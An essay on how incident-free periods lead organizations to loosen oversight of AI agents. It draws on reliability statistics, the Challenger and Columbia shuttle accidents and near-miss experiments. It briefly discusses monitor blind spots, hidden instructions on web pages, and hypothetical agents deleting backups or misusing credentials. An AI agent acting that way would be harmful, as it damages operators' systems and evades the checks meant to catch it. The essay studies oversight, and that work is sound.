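# How Periods Without Incidents Shape the Risks Organizations Accept From AI Agents

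## What a period without incidents can and cannot show

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's internal systems. Organizations that deploy agents must decide how much an agent may do before a person reviews its work, and they tend to revisit that decision as they gain experience. Often that experience is a quiet period, a stretch of operation in which nobody recorded an incident. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside what its operators had authorized. The question of how much trust a quiet period can justify is much older than AI agents, and a good part of the answer comes from surgery, aircraft software and self-driving cars.

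Suppose a team's coding agent must ask an engineer before it runs any command that changes something outside its own workspace. After 10,000 sessions, the incident log is empty. Engineers approve nearly every request, waiting for approval takes hours a day, and somebody proposes letting the agent act without it. Accepting the proposal would raise the team's risk tolerance, which is the level of risk an organization accepts in practice. Risk tolerance shows in the permissions an organization grants, the supervision it keeps and the warnings that make it stop. The team would be raising its tolerance because of the empty log, without any new test results or safeguards.

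### How an incident reaches the log

An incident enters the log only if someone in the organization notices it, recognizes it as an incident, and reports it to the log used for the decision. The detection rate is the share of incidents that someone notices and recognizes, and the reporting rate is the share of those that someone then reports. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all incidents that reach the log, so a team that notices one incident in five and reports one in ten of those logs 2% of its incidents.

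An empty log can mean that failures were rare, that nobody could see them, or that people saw them and did not report them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging AI systems that act in the physical world, adds limited use, cautious operators and chance as possible explanations, and recommends reading field records together with exposure and monitoring coverage. Exposure is the amount of operation in which an incident could have happened, and it is easy to overstate. If the agent only read files and answered questions in 7,000 of the team's 10,000 sessions, the team's exposure to destructive commands is the other 3,000 sessions.

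Suppose a cautious engineer on this team once refused a command that would have wiped a production database. The incident log would remain empty, even though this was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or a late intervention. People can even come to see repeated near misses as proof of safety, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance.

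Teams seldom know what share of incidents they detect or report. In hospitals, which have a long history of checking, reporting systems pick up only a small share of the problems they are meant to collect. Operators of agents often rely on a monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious activity for review. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a monitor which is itself an agent inherits the limitations of the agents it supervises, and treats the reliability of monitors as an open problem. If a monitor raises no alarm in 10,000 sessions, there may have been nothing to flag, or the monitor may have missed it.

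### When silence counts as evidence

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is, taken literally, wrong or at least too strong. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it in 2009 using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. The observation favours the hypothesis that made it more probable, and the size of the ratio measures how strongly. Sober's main example was the fossil record. Failing to find fossils of intermediate forms counts against common ancestry, but very little when such fossils were unlikely to be found even if common ancestry is true.

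The team wants to know whether the agent is safe or unsafe. The empty log is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe agent would have been likely to produce an entry. If a safe agent would never produce an entry and an unsafe one would have done so with 95% probability, an empty log is 20 times as likely with a safe agent as with an unsafe one. If the unsafe agent had only a 5% chance of producing an entry, the ratio is about 1.05, and the team has learned almost nothing, however many sessions the log covers.

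In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the deep past routinely reason from missing evidence, even in fields where they were never very likely to find any. Brewer considers such appeals legitimate because they give researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. That may be right about geology, but the disagreement matters less for an agent team than it seems. The obvious auxiliary hypothesis for the team is that the log would have caught an incident, and the likelihood ratio depends on whether that is true.

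### The rule of three

How high could the incident rate still be after a silent run? Call the rate per session p, and suppose for now that sessions are independent and every incident reaches the log. One session passes without incident with probability 1 − p, and n sessions in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run becomes a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

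Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 sessions without a recorded incident, the bound is 0.03%, or about one session in 3,300. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than the bound, 10,000 sessions would pass without a recorded incident less than 5% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting operations with no deaths or no complications at all. They examined published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12% per procedure, depending on the series. Eypasch and colleagues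 thought it premature, even irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice based on a single series like these.

Surgeons can hardly overlook a lost limb. An agent's team can easily overlook a deleted file or a credential used for the wrong purpose. Let d be the share of incidents that reach the log, that is, the detection rate times the reporting rate. A session now leaves an entry with probability p × d, the same derivation bounds p × d by 3/n, and so

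p ≤ 3/(n × d)

If every incident is detected (d = 1), the upper bound on the incident rate after 10,000 sessions with none logged is still 0.03%. If only 2% are detected (d = 0.02), the bound is 1.5%. At that rate, there would have been about 150 incidents in the period that the team remembers as quiet. About three would be expected in the log, with a one-in-twenty chance of none.

The rule also assumes that the team fixed n in advance, which teams rarely do. Suppose a team restarts the count after every incident and drops approvals after the first clean run of 10,000 sessions. An agent with a true rate of 3 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing on any given attempt, but with repeated attempts it will pass after roughly 64,000 sessions on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that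 stays valid however often a developer checks it and whenever the developer decides to stop. It bounds a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen before. Li, Hays and colleagues tested the method on sessions drawn at random from a pool of about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. With trusted labels throughout, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this probability was below 10%. When a cheap, imperfect labeller replaced most of the trusted labels, one version of the method needed 8,943.

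Li and colleagues also had to require that every true failure have some chance of receiving a trusted check. Without that condition, a labeller could miss one type of failure every time, and no number of sessions would put a bound on how often it happens. In the formula above, d would be zero for that type of failure, and the bound would go to infinity.

### A worked example

It is hard to base a decision on an upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends instead including what is already known and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward. To do this with Bayes' rule, one assigns each hypothesis a probability before seeing the log, multiplies it by the probability of the log under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

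Suppose the agent causes an incident either once in 1,000 sessions or once in 100,000, the team considers the two rates equally likely, and people report every incident they notice. If they notice every incident, the probability that 10,000 sessions pass without a report is about 0.005% at the high rate and 90% at the low rate. A clean record is therefore about 20,000 times as likely at the low rate. It reduces the probability of the high rate from 50% to almost zero, so the team has good reason to trust it.

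If 2% of incidents are detected, the probability of an empty log is 82% for the high-rate agent and 99.8% for the low-rate agent. An empty log therefore lowers the probability that the agent has the high rate only from 50% to about 45%.

The team is probably in a worse position than either of these, because it does not know its detection rate. If full detection and 2% detection are also equally likely, independently of the incident rate, each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%.

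| Incident rate | Detection rate | Chance of 10,000 silent sessions | Probability after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 82% | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 90% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 99.8% | 37% |

The high rate now has a probability of about 30%, and the probability that detection is weak has risen from 50% to about 67%. Weak detection makes an empty log likely whatever the agent does, so an empty log is some evidence of weak detection. A team that treats an empty log only as a good sign about its agent overlooks this evidence about its monitoring.

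Before seeing the log, the team should have expected about five incidents per 10,000 future sessions, assuming conditions stay the same. After seeing it, the team should expect 0.1 if every incident gets logged, 4.6 if only 2% do, and about 3 if it doesn't know which is true. Measuring the detection rate usually takes less work than running another 10,000 sessions. The team could plant twenty harmless fake incidents and count how many reach the log. If three do, the detection rate is unlikely to be as low as 2%. However, this tests detection only for the kinds of incident the team has thought of.

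### Littlewood and Strigini on very reliable software

All this assumed just two possible rates. Engineers who certify aircraft or railway software face a harder version, in which the rate could be almost anything and the requirement is extreme. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record is worth there. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and started from a prior meant to express complete ignorance of it. After a failure-free period t0, the probability of surviving a further period t is then

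t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours, roughly the level required in civil aviation, would take a billion hours of failure-free operation, which is more than 100,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that nobody is quite so ignorant, so they also worked out what an assessor would need to believe beforehand. Suppose the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the system has run for a thousand hours without failing. In one of their solutions, the assessor must have believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. In other solutions, the figure is closer to 50%. The test therefore adds almost nothing to the assessor's prior confidence.

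If the agent team detects every incident, the formula gives a 50% chance of an incident in the next 10,000 sessions and a 10% chance of none in the next 90,000. If the team detects only 2% of incidents, the quiet period provides only as much evidence as 200 sessions with full detection, and there is a 50% chance of an incident, detected or not, in the next 200 sessions.

Debugging doesn't solve the problem either, because each further gain in reliability takes more testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures are found and fixed early, which leaves those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of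 running.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and stood by the basic message. They rejected the reading, which had spread in the meantime, that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show; the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Once the number of trials is no longer the bottleneck, they wrote, doubt shifts to other things, such as whether the test oracle (whatever decides if a run counted as a failure) is trustworthy. AI agents already seem to be in that situation, since it is easy to run 10,000 sessions but not to judge them all correctly.

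If strong confidence has to come mostly from prior belief, it matters whether that belief is well founded. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that risk figures should include the chance that the original safety assessment was wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX and at Fukushima. Strigini (2025) gave a stylized example in a workshop talk. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, and the other 10% have a risk of one in a hundred, then a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the riskier 10%.

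A quiet period is good evidence against a high accident risk. An aircraft model with a one-in-a-hundred risk of an accident per flight would complete 500 flights without one less than 1% of the time, so a few hundred uneventful flights nearly rule out a risk that high. They don't help distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million. Strigini therefore says that surprise-free operation under strict monitoring will rightly reassure us, and the monitoring is essential to that claim.

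### What breaks the calculation

Every formula so far assumes that past and future sessions are drawn from the same distribution. The team's proposal violates this assumption because all 10,000 of its past sessions included an engineer who could refuse the agent's actions, so the team has no experience of the agent acting alone.

The old record would be hard to adjust to fit, because a refused command has no outcome to inspect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with a safety monitor in a self-driving car. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The paper also shows that records that count failures but omit their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when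 assessors try to use them conservatively.

Changes to the model raise a similar difficulty. A new version, a rewritten prompt or one extra permission may barely affect behaviour, or it may introduce a fault that no earlier session could have triggered. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the possible damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without failure.

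Discarding the whole record after every change would still be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes the habit of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it, and calculates how much new evidence the old can replace. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with its software unchanged, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point more winter driving adds almost nothing. A team that removes human approval can hardly claim 90% confidence that the new arrangement is no more dangerous, so its old record should replace much less new evidence than in the driving example.

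The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions of one agent share a model, a prompt, a set of credentials and often a codebase. A condition that makes the agent misbehave, such as an expired certificate or a web page with hidden instructions, can be absent for months and then affect hundreds of sessions in one afternoon. Suppose the 10,000 sessions cover 50 kinds of task, and each kind either always triggers the failure or never does. The team then has 50 trials rather than 10,000, and by the rule of three, up to about 6% of task kinds could be dangerous. Safeguards may not fail independently either. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of one program, so that one version could cover for another. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some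 inputs are hard for everybody. An agent and a monitor that share training data may well fail on the same cases.

Some events are so rare and so damaging that no feasible quiet period gives useful evidence about their risk. An agent that destroys a company's backups once in a million sessions will get through 10,000 sessions without doing so 99% of the time. The best-known calculation of this kind is for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, quoted the report's key figure of 275 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive without a failure to show with 95% confidence a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million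 miles. This is the rule of three again, 3 divided by the target rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The size of an incident affects the decision as well as the statistics. An upper bound of 0.03% per session is small for an incident that takes an hour to clean up. But if the incident would cost $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as $3,000 per session.

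*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of system on a scale small enough to contain the risk, then extending the scale as safe operation accumulates. The team could let its agent skip approval for reversible commands in a few repositories, restart the exposure count from zero, and widen the permission later. The scheme depends on the team noticing what goes wrong in the early stages. If the team detects only 2% of incidents, an agent that averages one incident per 1,000 sessions has a 98% chance of completing a 1,000-session stage with no detected incidents.

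## The space shuttle: how damage without disaster became acceptable

NASA had unusually good information about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. After each launch, the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters fell into the sea, ships recovered them, and engineers took them apart and examined the seals. They missed this inspection only once in 24 flights, when the fourth flight's boosters sank, so they detected close to 100% of the seal damage. NASA knew of the damage for more than four years but kept flying the shuttle. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

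Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each of the "field joints" between cylinders, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from burning fuel. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold. In 1977, NASA required shuttle subsystems to be at least fail-safe, meaning the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

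### How erosion got an allowance

The first warning came from a pressure test in 1977. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the joint bent open, so the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". NASA and Thiokol kept the joint but fitted larger rings and thicker shims.

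On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Yet nobody raised the erosion at the top-level readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. A year later, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary O-ring might not seal once pressure had opened the joint. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The joint did not meet the fail-safe rule, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Managers at NASA and Thiokol continued to assume that the secondary O-ring would work in nearly all cases.

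Erosion returned to a field joint in February 1984. Thiokol now calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. The rings were never supposed to erode, but Marshall now accepted erosion up to a certain depth. Because of the 5% margin, it recorded the damage as "not a constraint to future launches".

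The preflight check made the damage more frequent. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the two rings, and they raised the standard pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch because putty could hide a leak at low pressure. The higher pressure left holes in the putty, and these holes later focused hot gas on the ring. Inspectors had found one field-joint anomaly in the first nine flights. After 200 pounds became standard, they found erosion or escaping gas on more than half of the flights. Witnesses from both organizations told the Commission that they had known of the connection between the test pressure and the damage.

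In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. In two field joints, hot gas blew past the primary ring before it had sealed, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this "blow-by" more likely, that it could happen again on the next flight, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The top-level review received a one-page version of an 18-page analysis, and that page did not mention temperature.

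Worse damage followed that April, in a booster's nozzle joint. The primary O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary O-ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which in principle blocked flights until someone resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it six times in a row. Mulloy blamed the damage on a leak check done at too low a pressure, and this explanation let him keep relying on the erosion calculation for the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the calculation was at least suspect for the field joints because it had been so wrong about the nozzle joint.

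In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the problem in the tracking system, although the repair was still unfinished. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system showed the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew, but Mulloy later called that entry an error.

The Commission found a flaw in the tracking rule. Reviewers followed up only anomalies outside the experience of earlier flights, so each safe flight with a damaged ring widened the range of damage that nobody had to explain.

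### The night before launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. In 1985 Thiokol had tested how well a compressed O-ring follows the metal as a joint opens. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster the joint opened within a fraction of a second. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience.

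The testimony collected by the Commission shows how Thiokol came to withdraw its recommendation against launching. When others on the call asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against it. The 24 previous flights had all been at 53°F or warmer, but Mulloy cited their success under the existing launch criteria and objected that Thiokol was inventing a new one on the eve of a launch.

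Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol recommended launch. Lund testified that his team had always had to show that the boosters were ready, but that evening they were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that even if they had proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of them held.

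The Commission also learned that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy discussed rough seas in the booster recovery area with the shuttle program manager. He did not mention the argument with Thiokol, which he considered settled at his level.

### The flights left off the graph

Seven earlier flights had heat damage in the field joints, at ring temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest flight had three affected rings, the warmest had two and the others had one each, so a plot of these flights forms a shallow U with no clear trend. In a 1989 paper on this plot, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley recount that it left out the flights without damage because people felt that those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. Cherry reprints the paper's introduction in *Challenger*, a teaching note from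 the University of Waterloo.

With those flights included, the pattern is clear. Inspectors had examined the boosters of 23 flights. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 23, regardless of temperature, the four coldest would all have been damaged only about once in 250 times. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F dividing line comes from the data. The 16 undamaged flights supplied the missing information. Engineers had opened their joints and found them intact, so these flights were evidence that warm joints usually stayed undamaged.

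Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley modelled how the chance of damage varied with temperature and used the result in a wider risk assessment. They estimated that the probability of catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, object that such models are badly suited to extrapolating so far, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F. They would rely more on expert judgement about how the joint behaves. The 13% is therefore a rough figure, though the rubber tests also support the finding that cold raises the risk. If the figure was about right, Challenger had roughly a seven in eight chance of surviving its launch. Had it survived, the next engineer to object to a cold launch would have had to argue against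 a successful flight at 31°F.

Writers disagree about who was to blame for the missing flights. The information designer Edward Tufte blamed Thiokol's engineers, arguing that one proper scatterplot would have stopped the launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not have the temperatures of all the flights and had tried to get them. They add that the engineers especially feared blow-by, and that the two flights compared that night differed greatly. At 53°F the grease behind the rings was jet black over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while at 75°F it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he had described much the same contrast to the Commission in 1986. A full table would also have included some reassuring results, since three test motors fired on the ground at 40 to 49°F had shown no ring damage.

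### Feynman on surviving as evidence

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and management the lower ones. A 1 in 100,000 chance would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of main engine failure alone at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to claimed it was 1 in 100,000.

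The shuttle's 24 successful flights in a row could not show whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as management did. A run that long would happen 79% of the time at the engineers' estimate and almost always at management's, so the clean record was only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate. Feynman argued that if the risk were as high as the engineers thought, flights should show troubles and near failures long before a loss, and the shuttle's flights had shown them. A safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed, also suggested a high risk. NASA officials replied that crewed spaceflight relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, management's figure was so far from the judgement of its engineers.

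Feynman most sharply criticized a calculation made after the 53°F flight. Erosion had gone a third of the way through a ring's radius, and a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Nobody knew why the erosion had stopped at one third, so NASA had no basis for assuming it would stop there next time. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value. He likened the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The 24 successes made a very high loss rate unlikely, but without an explanation of the erosion, NASA did not know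 which future flights would resemble the past ones.

### Why Vaughan rejected the gamble

The Commission thought that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), that she had at first expected to find misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers". In the National Archives, she came to think that the Commission had misunderstood NASA's technical language. Engineers and managers had followed their procedures consistently, and after each flight they had tried to find the fault and fix it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, made normalization of deviance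 the centre of her explanation.

Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* describes the signals available to someone deciding on the next flight as mixed, weak or routine. They were mixed when a flight without damage followed one with damage and seemed to confirm the latest fix. The cold-weather damage of January 1985 was a weak signal because the cold seemed a freak event; Thiokol called it the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once damage appeared on most flights, it became a routine signal that the boosters were behaving as predicted. Anomalies were also common throughout the shuttle, so one more did not stand out.

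Production pressure and structural secrecy kept this going at NASA. Politicians and NASA's own leaders had set goals that the agency lacked the resources to meet, and keeping to the launch schedule helped secure its annual funding. NASA grounded the shuttle for faults that plainly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous damage that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way specialization and reporting lines keep information from people who could act on it, even if nobody intends to hide anything. The 18 pages that became one are an example.

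Her account explains some things that a knowing gamble does not, such as why managers kept citing the second ring as a backup after officially giving up on it. But part of the evidence is testimony from people who had every reason to say they had believed the launch was safe. Not everyone accepted the deviance as normal, either. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that a field-joint failure could cost lives, and his colleague Robert Ebeling told other members of the seal team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a fix. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the managers knowingly gambled, replacing them might help, but if they followed the rules and still went wrong, their successors could do the same.

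### Foam

In 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger disaster, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the organizational causes to the program's "history and culture".

As with the O-rings, the design specifications did not allow for foam debris. But designers had expected launch and flight to damage some of the shuttle's heat-protection tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so when inspectors found foam damage after the first flight in 1981, they classed it as maintenance. Vaughan recounts that a few days after the accident, the program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." Feynman had seen the same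 reclassification in the main engines in 1986. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had begun to count only blades that broke completely and treated cracks as a maintenance problem.

Worried engineers wrote memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found none about foam. The lack of memos was poor evidence of safety, since engineers had treated foam damage as routine from the start and had little reason to write any. A risk analyst recalls in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) that NASA's head of mission safety and several astronauts were nonetheless concerned about the tiles in 1988.

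The parallel between the two accidents is strong, but it does not independently test Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and wrote most of the chapter that drew the comparison.

### Drift, and whether it is visible in advance

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the process in general terms in 1997. People at work keep adjusting what they do to save money and effort, and these adjustments push them towards the boundary of safe operation, which they may not see until they cross it. Sidney Dekker calls this "drift into failure". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and stresses Dekker's point that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify.

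Researchers who study high-reliability organizations try to explain why some hazardous operations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, seem to resist this tendency. The political scientist Todd La Porte, also writing in *NASA Cultures*, lists decentralized decisions, outside watchdogs and an unusual willingness to reward people for reporting errors. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe organizations that treat small failures as symptoms of a wider problem and let the people who know most about it decide, whatever their rank. Thiokol did the reverse on the night before the launch. But researchers choose these organizations largely for their good records, which can also come from luck.

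Accident research has the opposite bias. Investigators often study organizations that relaxed their standards and then had a disaster, but rarely those that relaxed them without one. The O-ring graph made the same mistake by leaving out the cases without damage. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Organizations also sometimes relax a standard because they have learned something, such as that a part is sturdier than its designers feared.

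The shuttle evidence partly answers the objection about hindsight. Ray, Boisjoly and Ebeling objected before the accident, so their warnings did not depend on knowing the outcome. Feynman also found the same loosening of standards in the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight. Drift was therefore visible in a system that had not caused a disaster, but this also makes it a poor predictor of which part will fail, or when. The objection is stronger for the foam case, which has no memos from worried engineers. Experiments on near misses can avoid the problem because researchers choose the outcomes themselves and can see how people judge a lucky escape.

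An organization can also check for drift before anything goes wrong by comparing what it accepts now with its original requirements and asking what it has learned that justifies the difference. For the O-rings in 1984, that would have meant comparing the original expectation of no erosion with an allowance for erosion based on a fitted curve and a laboratory test.

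## How people judge near misses: experiments and industry records

Experimenters can change how lucky an outcome was and keep everything else the same. Nobody can rerun the shuttle program that way to see how NASA would have treated the same eroded seals after a worse flight.

### The manager who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager responsible for an unmanned spacecraft. Pressed for time, the manager skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the craft could still send data because the sun happened to be favorably aligned. The rest read that the alignment was unfavorable and the craft was lost. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen later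 described the scenario for business readers in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*.

Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure. The manager's decisions were identical in all three cases and participants could read them, so they had less reason to judge by results than people who can't see how a manager decided. If anything, the near miss should have counted against the manager more than the success did, because it showed the flaw was real. Managers rated this way have little reason to draw attention to a close call.

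The later experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants ran the daily operations of a Mars rover, using estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone received the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants had simply learned from the extra information, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A software team could therefore become less careful with an AI agent without changing the risk figure in its planning documents.

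*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants imagined having just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against floods. There were about 100 participants, a mix of MBA students and people with an interest in risk, according to ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011). One group heard nothing about the past, another heard of a near miss the previous year, and another heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who heard about near misses were less likely to buy insurance, including those with a special interest in risk.

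Three lucky seasons are very little evidence of safety. Even if storms damaged such a house in 60% of seasons, it would escape damage three seasons in a row about 6% of the time, so three undamaged seasons can't rule out a risk that high by the 5% standard behind the rule of three. In a further experiment, about evacuating before a hurricane, Dillon and colleagues told participants the probability of damage and varied it. Near-miss information still had a strong effect.

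Why people relax after near misses is less clear. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses did not change people's general willingness to take risks. People who read about a near miss that caused no visible damage became more optimistic, and this optimism accounted for some of the drop in precautions.

### "It held" or "it almost failed"

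People can accurately describe most near misses either as disasters that did not happen or as disasters that almost happened. A storm that passed without flooding a house may show that the house can withstand it, or that the storm turned at the last minute. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared these interpretations in scenarios about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held among people with different levels of real expertise.

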